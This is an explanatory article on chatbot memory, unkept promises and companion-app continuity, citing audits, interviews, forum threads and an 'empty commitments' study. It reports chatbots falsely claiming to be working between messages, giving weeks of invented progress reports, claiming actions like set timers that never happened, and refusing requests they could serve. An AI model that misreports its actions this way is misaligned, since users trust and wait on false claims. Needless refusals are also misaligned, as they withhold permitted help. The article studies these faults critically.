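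Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of memories contained psychological information, mostly wishes and preferences. One example is "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. Other entries were more intimate, including one about a fear of failure in career decisions.

The Nirvana example also shows how a memory can go beyond what the user typed. The study reports 84% accuracy, but this figure measures how many of the words in a memory also occur in the user's messages or earlier memories, so a false sentence made of familiar words would score well. In a more useful test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not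 receive. ChatGPT's saved memories were therefore mostly faithful, and users have less reason to worry about invented facts than about how many true ones it keeps.

In a September 2026 audit, Zaman and Hoque compared the health information in users' chats and memories. They used the same classifier, the open model Llama 3.3, on both. They grouped the memories by the conversation that produced them, which gave 7,051 groups from 766 users. The classifier found health disclosures in 41% of these groups and 21% of conversations, and Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory disproportionately keeps the most sensitive details.

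Its own numbers do not support this. Of the 2,899 memory groups that counted as health disclosures, 62% fell into a category for age, gender or occupation given as background to a health question. The classifier also scored each group for risk, and it gave 5,760 of the 7,051 groups the lowest score, which means no personal health data. Only 1,291 groups, or 18%, scored higher, so more than half of the supposed health disclosures got the lowest score. By this measure, memories contain health data slightly less often than chats do. Serious risks were equally common in both, at 3.6%. Symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in chats but only 4% in memories.

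The researchers also found that memory can turn a passing complaint into a lasting trait. In one example, a question about a current illness became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". This finding is more convincing as a possibility than as a trend, because the paper doesn't count how often it happened, and the researchers had a model replace personal details in the examples to protect the donors. Still, such a note can affect an answer months later, when the cough has gone, which the original chat could not do by itself.

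Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, counted 12,112 individual memories, also from 766 users. The data apparently came from the same donations, so the two analyses shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Garimella had a model judge whether users had requested each memory, instead of searching for words, and found that they had requested only 0.6%. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. A few held much more sensitive information, including a list of psychiatric drugs with doses, and a database username and password from a student's homework.

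Garimella also found that 703 memories, from more than a quarter of the users, identified somebody else, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner. Every cue discussed so far is aimed at the user, so the other people identified in these memories see no notice and have no list of memories to open.

All three audits describe ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. According to Zaman and Hoque, OpenAI had replaced that list as the default by September 2026, and users' data exports no longer seemed to include memory entries. Outsiders may therefore be unable to repeat these audits on the system that most people now use. Claude may be easier to study, since Anthropic says that its exports include all memory data. However, Zaman and Hoque found no memory field in their own Claude exports.

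### When the chatbot forgets

Users who underestimate a chatbot's memory are unpleasantly surprised when it brings up an old fact, while those who overestimate it discover their mistake when the chatbot forgets one. *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, is based on interviews with twelve frequent users, eight of ChatGPT and four of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Most used free versions. Danisan recruited people who could recall the chatbot forgetting something important, so the thesis cannot show how often this happens.

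Ten of the twelve participants said they felt annoyed or frustrated. Six described something stronger, such as hurt or disappointment, when the chatbot lost personal information. One compared the lapse to a sister forgetting a birthday. Another, who thought of the chatbot as "just a robot", felt disappointed for perhaps a millisecond.

In their explanations, participants often assumed that memory should be easy for a computer. One asked how a chatbot could do so much yet fail at something so trivial, and wished they had known from the start how limited its memory was. Another spoke to the chatbot as if to a person with dementia. Four came to understand the technical limits better over time.

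Danisan did not try to establish what went wrong in each case, and participants could not easily tell. The causes must have varied. One person had spent at least 30 hours talking to a single character on Character.AI, whose free version reportedly had a context window of about 3,000 tokens, so almost all of that history must have dropped out of the window. Another had been in a minor car crash and wanted a letter from driver B's viewpoint, but ChatGPT kept writing as driver A even after a correction. In that case the right fact was probably in the window and the model misused it, which no memory feature would have prevented.

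People mostly handled these lapses by giving the chatbot the information again. They corrected it, steered the conversation elsewhere, or opened a new chat and restated everything. One person copied old conversations and condensed them into bullet points. Another pinned important messages, using a feature Character.AI had added. This person would also insist on a version of events until the character accepted it, or else abandon that character.

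A chatbot's reply to a correction can also misleadingly suggest memory. One participant recalled ChatGPT answering along the lines of "silly me, I forgot", as if it had now remembered the fact. The model had the fact again only because the user had just typed it. Unless the software also saved it, ChatGPT could make the same mistake in the next chat.

The chatbot's forgetting also made some people more guarded. Three participants said they shared less or gave fewer details afterwards, while two said they were as open as before or more so. This is consistent with Jo and colleagues' finding that people told a chatbot more about their health when it remembered earlier calls, although so few interviews add little evidence.

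Some people lost information they had deliberately saved. In 2026 the forum user Deltarune, in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, complained that ChatGPT's new summary could not preserve exact details as the old list of saved memories had. Others in the thread said ChatGPT now recalled only part of the writing rules and working instructions they had stored. One feared that a careful record of medication and follow-up dates would shrink to a remark about insomnia and sleeping pills. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories. OpenAI's documentation nonetheless labels the old list "legacy", though users with the option can switch back to it.

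These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, but the problem they describe follows from the design, because a summary has to leave things out and the software selects what to omit. Someone who needs an exact instruction followed every time would do better to put it in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which users write themselves, although one person in the thread had already run out of room there.

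Repeating a lost fact takes effort and reduces privacy. If the nurse explains the epilepsy again in three new chats, the diagnosis is stored in four conversations and perhaps in a saved memory. Anyone who later wants ChatGPT to forget it must find every copy.

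## Promises to remind, wait or report back

A chatbot's false promise to remember something may go unnoticed for months, but a user who is promised a finished piece of work by tomorrow will wait for it. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes how the site's senior AI editor gave ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries on early British black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and asked for a spreadsheet. ChatGPT recommended doing the transcription itself and said its next message would contain a download link. When the editor asked an hour later how much longer it needed, ChatGPT said two or three hours. Nothing had arrived by the next day. ChatGPT then wrote that it could not work on a task after a reply had ended, which meant it had not been working on the spreadsheet between messages.

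Other people waited much longer. In *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one subscriber describes asking GPT-4o to compare two versions of some equations about fluid flow. ChatGPT wrote that the simulations would take 10 to 20 days. It gave progress updates and preliminary results, claimed for more than a week to be "double checking", and after nearly a month wrote that it could not run the simulations. Another user asked for website text on 22 October 2024 and was still waiting on 30 October. A third waited about a month for a radio play in the style of a detective series popular in Germany, received download links that did not work, and paid for another month to see how it would end.

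Waiting does more harm to people who use ChatGPT to make up for a poor memory. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a user with attention deficit disorder and a brain injury describes losing track of what ChatGPT had promised, and sometimes noticing only weeks later that the work had never arrived.

The voice version of ChatGPT had the same problem with a wait of only minutes. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, a reporter asked it to start a ten-minute timer for cookies. It replied that it had started one and would say when the time was up, but after thirty minutes nothing had happened. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* describes a popular video in which a man asks the voice version to time him running a mile. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026), ChatGPT made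 up a finishing time. When an interviewer asked about the video in April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the fault "a known issue" and thought a fix might take another year.

### Why a chatbot can promise work it will not do

A language model runs only when software sends it text. According to OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the model may then call tools, receive their results and continue until it writes a message marked as the end of its turn. This returns control to the application. Unless the application can restart the model on its own, the model does nothing more until the user writes again.

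People often answer a large request with "I'll have it ready tomorrow" and keep working after they send the message. A language model trained on human writing can give the same reply, but it stops running when the reply ends. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Commitments* that companies give a model a list of its tools but almost never tell it whether it will run again. The model's context window then contains little that would rule out the promise.

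Users have suggested other causes. In *Let me get working on that for you*, someone who had waited 20 minutes for ChatGPT to "work" blamed its deep research feature, which does spend several minutes preparing a report. This can't be the whole explanation, because people reported the problem in October 2024, before OpenAI launched the feature. A participant in the simulations thread suspected that the model had picked up the habit from training with tools that make users wait, such as one that runs computer code for up to a minute. This is plausible, but the participant offered no test of it.

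A single false promise can turn into weeks of progress reports because the model receives it again with every new message. When the TechRadar editor asked how long the spreadsheet would take, an estimate in hours was a natural continuation of the conversation. ChatGPT generated its later confession in the same way, and that was partly wrong too. It wrote that the editor's question had "paused the build", but there was no build. The subscriber with the fluid equations reported that ChatGPT admitted it could not run simulations, then offered another analysis that would take ten days. Asking a chatbot what it is doing between messages therefore produces more text of the same kind, which may or may not be true.

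The send button was a better guide than ChatGPT's promises to whether the model was working. One forum participant pointed out that the button turned into a stop symbol while the model was running, and that the model had stopped once the symbol disappeared. Some users found that sending a message such as "How's it going?" got the work done, presumably because it started the model again, but another user tried this for two days and received nothing useful.

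### Empty commitments

Tang and colleagues use the term "empty commitment" for a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the system's tools or runtime can carry out the action. A turn covers everything the system does between receiving a user's message and handing back control, and the runtime determines when the system runs. Unlike a promise that someone could have kept but broke, an empty commitment is impossible to keep from the start, so a checker can detect it from one reply and a description of the system.

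The definition builds on an older way of writing down commitments between software agents:

commitment = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Here x owes y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x from the promise. Suppose the nurse with epilepsy asks a chatbot for a reminder to take a tablet at 9 p.m., and the chatbot agrees. The chatbot is x, the nurse is y, φ is the clock reaching nine, and α is sending the reminder. The window δ might be ten minutes, and ρ might be the nurse cancelling the request. The commitment is empty if the chatbot has no way to carry out α within δ once φ holds. That depends on its tools and on whether it can act after its turn ends, schedule later actions, keep information between conversations, and assign tasks to people.

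An empty commitment can fail in three ways. In a capability failure, the system cannot do what it promised. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the system will not be running, and the system has no scheduler to start it running. In an agentive failure, someone else would have to act, and the system cannot pass the task to them.

Tang and colleagues also count two related faults. A false action claim reports an action as done when no tool call did it. An unanchored promise is one that the system could keep, but the model does not call the tool that would make it happen. The nurse could meet any of these:

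| Reply to the nurse | What the chatbot has | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll email you at nine." | No email tool | Empty commitment (capability) |
| "I'll remind you at nine." | No scheduler | Empty commitment (temporal) |
| "A pharmacist will call you at nine." | No way to reach a pharmacist | Empty commitment (agentive) |
| "Done, your reminder is set." | A scheduler that the model did not call | False action claim |
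| "I'll remind you at nine." | A scheduler that the model did not call | Unanchored promise |
| "I'll remind you at nine." | A scheduler that the model called | None |

The definition leaves out offers, such as "Want me to draft it?", and promises that depend on the user's next message, because the system will run again when that message arrives. It also leaves out claims about present work, such as ChatGPT's message to the TechRadar editor that a stage of the work was "in progress". The checker looks only for claims about completed actions and promises about future ones. The cookie timer produced one of each, a false action claim ("I've started") and an empty commitment ("I'll let you know"). Claims about present work kept several of the forum users waiting.

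### How often models make them

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise. Ninety-three asked for a reminder or follow-up. The rest, in groups of 50, asked the chatbot to watch for an event, have a person get in touch, deliver something later, or remember a fact for next time. The researchers sent every request to models in five setups:

- no tools at all
- basic tools, such as a clock, a calculator and a document search
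- basic tools and a scheduler
- basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations
- basic tools and a way to pass cases to human staff

The tools were simulated, so no real reminders went out. In half of the runs, the model also received a short, accurate description of when it would run and what it could keep. The model played either a general assistant or a support agent for a fictional energy company.

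The main test collected 23,440 replies from four small open-weight models, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. When set up as general assistants with no tools and no description of their runtime, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. Empty commitments made up 37.2% of replies and false action claims 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen to 59.7% for Ministral. In another 41.2% of replies, the models said they could not do what the user wanted or explained how the user could do it.

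Each added tool mainly removed the failures it was suited to prevent. The failure rate was 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with access to staff and 14.8% with the scheduler. Models that had a scheduler still promised to send emails or remember things. They also made no tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, not counting replies that mainly asked the user a question. The support agent failed less often than the general assistant, but it promised other people's work much more often. With no tools, 27.3% of its promises said somebody else would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant.

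Models failed most often when asked to remember something. Without tools, 82.0% of replies to these requests failed, compared with 18.8% for requests to watch for an event. "I'll remember that" may be the most natural answer to "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish", while models have had more practice at declining to set alarms. With a memory tool, the model still said in 10.4% of all replies that it had saved a preference when it had not called the tool. Only 50 of the 293 requests concerned memory, so if nearly all of these false claims answered those requests, more than half of the memory requests would have received one. Users of a chatbot built on a small model have little reason to trust it when it says it has saved something.

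The overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Tang and colleagues generated 153 of the requests from templates, because real chat logs contained almost no requests for later action and none of those passed their review. Without tools, models failed in 51.7% of replies to the template requests, 26.2% to requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% to customer-support requests. A test with fewer memory requests would have had a lower overall rate.

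The checker also makes mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the promises and judged the replies, and fixed rules decided in most cases whether the setup could keep each promise. Two people labelled 300 of the replies without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of its failure verdicts (a precision of 0.69). The typical false alarm was a reply that they read as declining the request or asking a question. The researchers therefore give 31.5% as a lower bound for the small models. This is roughly 45.9% multiplied by 0.69, which assumes that false alarms are equally common in every setup. Adding back the failures that the checker missed gives about 34%, which is probably a better estimate than 45.9%.

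GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions and made no false action claims in 5,860 replies. It graded its own work and ran with different settings from the small models, but lenient grading is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the small models' lower bound is seven times its rate. When it had a scheduler, it backed 34.8% of its replies with a tool call. The scheduler could fully serve only 193 of the 293 requests, so the calls covered at most about half of those 193. In many other replies it first asked a question, such as what time the user wanted.

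The test does not settle whether people still wait for work that nobody is doing. Every request in it asked for something later, but the TechRadar editor wanted a spreadsheet straight away and ChatGPT put it off. The test also stops after one reply, while the worst cases developed over days of progress reports. A model could do well on the test and still behave badly in those conversations.

Such promises appear to be rare per reply in real logs. Tang and colleagues sampled 49,368 replies from 2023 and 2024, written by OpenAI models that had no tools. Their checker judged the 6,569 that contained wording typical of a promise or a claim, such as "I'll" or "saved", and a random 1,994 of the rest. From these they estimated 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, but people confirmed only 7 of the 49 they examined. Most of the others were promises inside stories or emails that users had asked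 for. The corrected rate is about 0.39 per 1,000. At that rate, a service that sent a million replies a day would make almost 400 empty commitments daily.

### Three fixes and the refusals they cause

In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to say explicitly when they cannot fulfil an instruction, but it acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow the document. Tang and colleagues tested more specific remedies on the four small models.

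The simplest fix is to add a short paragraph of facts to the model's standing instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message", with no advice about what to do. The company can go further with a capability card, which forbids the model to promise any later action it has not arranged or to call anything done without a tool's confirmation, and names the tool to use. The most elaborate fix is to run the checker on every finished reply and have the model rewrite the ones it flags.

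A model could avoid empty promises by refusing every request, so the researchers also counted needless refusals, where the model turned down a request that the setup could have served. The table combines their starting rates with the changes they report for the general assistant.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
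| Stated facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

When models had no tools, stating the facts about their runtime removed nearly half of the failures. Missing information about the runtime therefore explains a good part of the problem, but many models still made promises after being told they could not act. When models had a scheduler, stating the facts made no difference.

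The card is harder to judge because it reduces one fault but adds another. With a scheduler, it prevented about 13 failures for every 17 needless refusals it added, out of the 293 requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each fault does. If a chatbot refuses to remind a nurse about a tablet, the nurse can set a phone alarm in half a minute, but if it makes an empty promise, the nurse may miss a dose. The card is worthwhile for anything important, though it may irritate people who only want a reminder to water the plants.

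Checking and rewriting has the best result in the table, but the comparison overstates how well it works. The same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then scored the results, so any failure it overlooked was neither fixed nor counted. The fix also needs an extra model call for each reply, and in this study the checker ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that chose a small model to save money would be paying for a much stronger one to read every reply, and it might do better to let the stronger model answer.

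None of the fixes made the models noticeably better at using the scheduler. The rewriting step never adds a missing tool call, so at best the nurse gets an honest refusal instead of a reminder. The choice of model may matter more. Llama failed in 50.2% of replies when it had no tools, but with a scheduler it called it in 77.1% of replies and almost never refused needlessly. Qwen failed least without tools but needlessly refused 15.0% of the requests that a scheduler could have served. The models seem to differ as much in how readily they agree to requests as in how well their replies match the tools they have. A company that picks the model with the fewest empty promises could end up with one that refuses to set reminders it could have set.

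### Misstated abilities in long conversations

Long conversations give a chatbot more chances to misstate what it can do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots and whose conversations showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, labelled the messages using 28 codes with written descriptions.

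One code covers messages in which a chatbot claims an ability or a limit that it does not have. These include promises it could not plausibly keep, claims to perform physical acts, and false promises of secrecy, so the totals cover more than empty commitments. Gemini applied the code to 83,342 messages. On average, these made up 36.7% of the chatbot messages in each person's log, and all 19 logs contained at least five such messages.

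The 36.7% is almost certainly too high. Moore and colleagues checked each code by having people label 20 messages. Gemini had flagged 14 of the 20 for this code, but most of the human raters agreed on only five of those. If that proportion held across all the logs, the true share would be about 13%, though with so few messages checked it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. They also report kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, as 0.25 for this code in their table and 0.08 in their text. Both are poor. Some of the disagreement arose because the human raters did not agree well with one another either.

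Even 6% would mean thousands of misleading messages. Some participants asked the right questions but got no reliable answer. One asked whether they could leave a thread and find all the work still there when they came back. Another complained that the chatbot contradicted itself about whether it had access to something: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't."

Conversations also tended to go on longer after a message that misstated the chatbot's abilities than after other messages at the same relative point. An unkept promise could cause this by bringing people back to ask for the result, as it did with the forum users. Long, intense conversations could equally lead a chatbot to make more extravagant claims, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations. The researchers selected people who had come to harm, without a comparison group, so the figures provide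 little evidence about ordinary users.

### When the promise is true

Many chatbots can now act between messages. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, describes trying a feature that lets ChatGPT carry out a request at a set time, and the reminder arrived by email. The feature is a tool that the model has to call, like the scheduler in the experiment. The TechRadar editor mentions ChatGPT's agent mode as the exception to its inability to work in the background.

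Whether an AI system can keep such a promise depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a page for developers, describes how a model can go on working while a slow tool runs, but the developer's application still has to run the tool and return the result. Two companies can therefore use the same model and show their customers the same message, "I'll let you know when it's finished", even though only one has built the software needed to do that.

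A promise to remind the user may not mean the same thing throughout a product. More than a year after ChatGPT gained scheduled reminders, its voice version still told users it had set timers when it had not. Someone who had asked for a reminder by text and received it on time had good reason to believe the voice version too.

*OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the new voice system OpenAI launched in July 2026, and *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) reports further improvements in September. If these or later changes fix the timer, people who remember the video may make the opposite mistake and keep distrusting a feature that works. The send button has also become a less reliable guide, since it can show no activity while a scheduled task is waiting to run.

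Before relying on a reminder for the next day, a user can test the product by asking for one in five minutes, in the same app and mode. If that reminder arrives, the product has a working scheduler. The model may still fail to call the scheduler the next time, as the small models sometimes did, so the nurse should also set a phone alarm for the tablets.

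## Signs of a continuing relationship

The forum users who waited weeks for ChatGPT to finish a task believed it was working between their messages. Companion apps, which are chatbots that companies design and sell as a friend, partner or confidant, encourage a broader belief of the same kind. Their users may come to feel that one particular partner is there the whole time, knows them, and will still be there next year. General assistants can also give this impression through a steady manner and a memory feature. ChatGPT users have reacted as strongly as anyone to losing a chatbot.

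### How an app presents one lasting partner

A companion usually keeps the same name and face from day to day. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika, a leading companion app, lets subscribers choose a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Users can also pay to change the companion's looks and personality. Replika charged $19.99 a month or $299.99 for a lifetime subscription, and the word "lifetime" suggests a partner that will last.

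Signs of a continuing relationship differ in how much stored information they require. An app can mention last month's holiday only if it has stored something about it. "Welcome back" requires only a record that the account has opened the app before. "I missed you" requires no record, because a model can write it to anyone, even though there was usually no model running between conversations that could have missed them.

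*Alignment Is Not Enough* describes research in which Replika users felt that the companion had needs and emotions they had to attend to. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), which examines reviews of Replika, reports that other users took its affection as a ploy to sell them the premium plan. Although the app expressed affection, another reviewer complained that it struggled to recall conversations from a short period of use.

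For *No license required*, a report by two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) opened a free account on Character.AI and talked to five of its most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters. The screen looked like a text-message conversation between two people. Three moving dots appeared before each reply, and the messages had no dates or times.

Character.AI sent regular emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message". The inbox preview showed a snippet of the message, but the email itself contained only a button leading back to the chat, where a new message was waiting. The subject line was accurate, but it left out that the company's software controlled when the message was sent. Hengesbach and Winters want lawmakers to ask the company what triggers these emails.

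Two groups that campaign for tighter rules argue that the lack of timestamps in Character.AI chats encourages people to get "lost" in a conversation. This is plausible, but the groups inspected the product and did not measure what users believed or how long they stayed. Without dates, a message from March can sit directly above one from June, so a few scattered evenings look like one unbroken conversation. Character.AI does keep a warning below the text box that users are talking to an AI and should treat everything it says as fiction. Another warning, that a therapist character is not a licensed professional, disappears once the user starts messaging.

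### What can change behind the name

Suppose the nurse talks every night to a companion called Ada. 爱范儿's Chinese article *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026) explains that a character like Ada comes from several layers of software. Written instructions define who Ada is, a language model determines how Ada phrases things, a memory feature selects what to bring back from old conversations, and content rules limit what Ada may say. The company can change any of these in an update without telling the nurse, or close the service.

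Ada's name, picture and old messages would look the same after most such changes. The chat log records what Ada has said, but it does not determine how Ada will answer tomorrow. There is a cue gap if the nurse assumes that Ada has not changed because the screen looks the same.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had signed up before February restore the earlier version.

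De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts had hardly changed over the same weeks of 2022. The researchers read 100 of the posts that software had classified as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to losing it altogether.

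Posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents this fivefold rise as causal evidence of harm to mental health. De Freitas and colleagues are more careful, saying the Reddit data cannot establish causation. The change almost certainly caused the outcry, since so many posts blamed it, but a rise from four posts in a self-selected forum is weak evidence of how many users suffered or how badly. Posts containing the word "refund" rose much more, from 3 to 321.

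To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. At random, they told some that the companion behaved as before and others that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original. Participants then rated how much they would mourn their old companion, out of 100:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the original |
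|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion by 12 points, but doubled the small amount of mourning when nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made people wonder whether the update had altered something they could not see. A restore button is therefore also a cue, and it can mislead users when an update has left their companion unchanged. Participants were predicting how they would feel about an imaginary loss, and they may feel differently after a real one.

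Users can also feel a loss when a company improves the software. In another experiment with 302 companion users, a hypothetical update that improved the companion's grasp of language raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. An update that let the companion talk to thousands more people at once, and fall in love with hundreds of them, raised it to 40. The same model already commonly answers many users at once, but an app that gives each person a private window and a named partner hides this.

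### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, then brought it back within days after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X from that period that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion built on ChatGPT, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

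The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write public posts to be noticed, so Lai's percentages describe the protest and not ChatGPT's users in general. They do show that people can come to treat a general assistant as a companion. Part of the anger was about having no say, since posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (28% against 15%), though they were not clearly more likely to express grief.

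After GPT-4o returned, selecting it no longer guaranteed that it would answer. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that in late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a chat about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. The switch may well have protected some people in distress, but it also made the model's name in the menu least reliable in the conversations where users were most likely to care which model was answering.

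OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had gained some of the warmth people missed. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around then, according to Hengesbach and Winters, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old GPT-4o conversations continue under newer models. The new model receives GPT-4o's replies as if they were its own and carries on from them. Someone who reopens a two-year-old chat with "Rui" finds the same title and transcript, but a different model writes the next reply.

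Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together. This makes sense if ChatGPT's memory feature could pass the same saved facts to GPT-5, because the facts could then survive the change even though the way the chatbot used them did not. Accounts averaged about ten posts each, so a fairly small number of committed campaigners influenced these figures.

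### Services that close or change hands

When a service closes, every part of it disappears at once. Lai summarises a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of people who lost their AI companions when the Soulmate app shut down. Some described the shutdown as a deletion, others as a departure or a death. Those who thought their companion could move to another service tried to recreate it there, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as gone for good.

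A Chinese rule against AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" (quoted in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026) came into force in July 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew companion apps, according to Stanciuc's *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026). ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes one woman, Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao stopped users talking to characters they had created, though 爱范儿 reports that it kept their data until 15 October, which gave users three months to save a record of those characters.

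Character.AI's characters may continue under a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Users could export their data or delete their accounts in the meantime. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, apps and AI models.

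The sale of Character.ai includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and state regulators are opposing it ahead of a court hearing this month. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the buyer's agreement in November depended on a court order transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again. If the court approves the transfer, a user could open the app in January and find the same character, picture and conversation, owned by a different company than when the user wrote the messages.

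### How a remembered past changes what people share

People have more to lose from such changes if a sense of shared history has led them to confide. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Many said they told the companion more over time. One began with "basic things" and shared more as the companion came to seem more human. Others said its memory and consistent presence made them feel heard, and four shared more than they had intended.

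The interviews fit Jo and colleagues' results, but they can't show how much of the change came from memory, because people also open up as they get used to a product. The Replika reviews show that the companions' memories are imperfect, although Chiu and Foote refer to their "perfect memory". Users may therefore have confided in companions that remembered less than the users believed.

Memory can also change what people fear. Several participants worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. Someone who sees the chat log as the foundation of a relationship has a reason to keep it, and so to leave the company's copy in place too.

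Accurate recall is not always welcome. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. Participants liked recall that continued a shared activity. One praised a companion for asking whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. Another enjoyed it when a character put the user's hand in his pocket, a familiar gesture between them, without announcing that he remembered it.

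The same people disliked memories that arrived at the wrong moment. One was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?", two days after a low mood. In a role-played life-or-death scene, a companion dropped the plot to soothe a fear of thunder it had on record. Another warned a user off cold drinks just after the user had asked for something iced. Participants also objected when a companion treated one experience as a fixed trait, or returned to a painful subject they had tried to close. They saw that the companion remembered the fact correctly but could not tell whether they wanted to hear it.

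They also wanted different kinds of control. One asked for the companion to check before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it kept. One had turned off unprompted messages. Guo and colleagues turned these complaints into instructions that make a model consider, for example, whether a memory is still true and whether this is the right time to mention it. Two AI judges, but no users, compared replies with and without the instructions in 400 pairs. Each judge preferred the instructed replies more often, by 15 and 23 percentage points. The margins fell to about 6 and 8 points in a smaller test against general advice on good conversation, so the gain from the memory rules themselves is probably small.

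### Users who know the partner is software

None of this requires users to think their companion is a person. Most of Chiu and Foote's participants did not regard it as conscious. One found it easier to confide in Replika "because she's just a bot" and would not judge them. De Freitas and colleagues found that 120 Replika users expected to mourn the companion more than a favourite brand (64 against 47 out of 100) but less than a pet (75).

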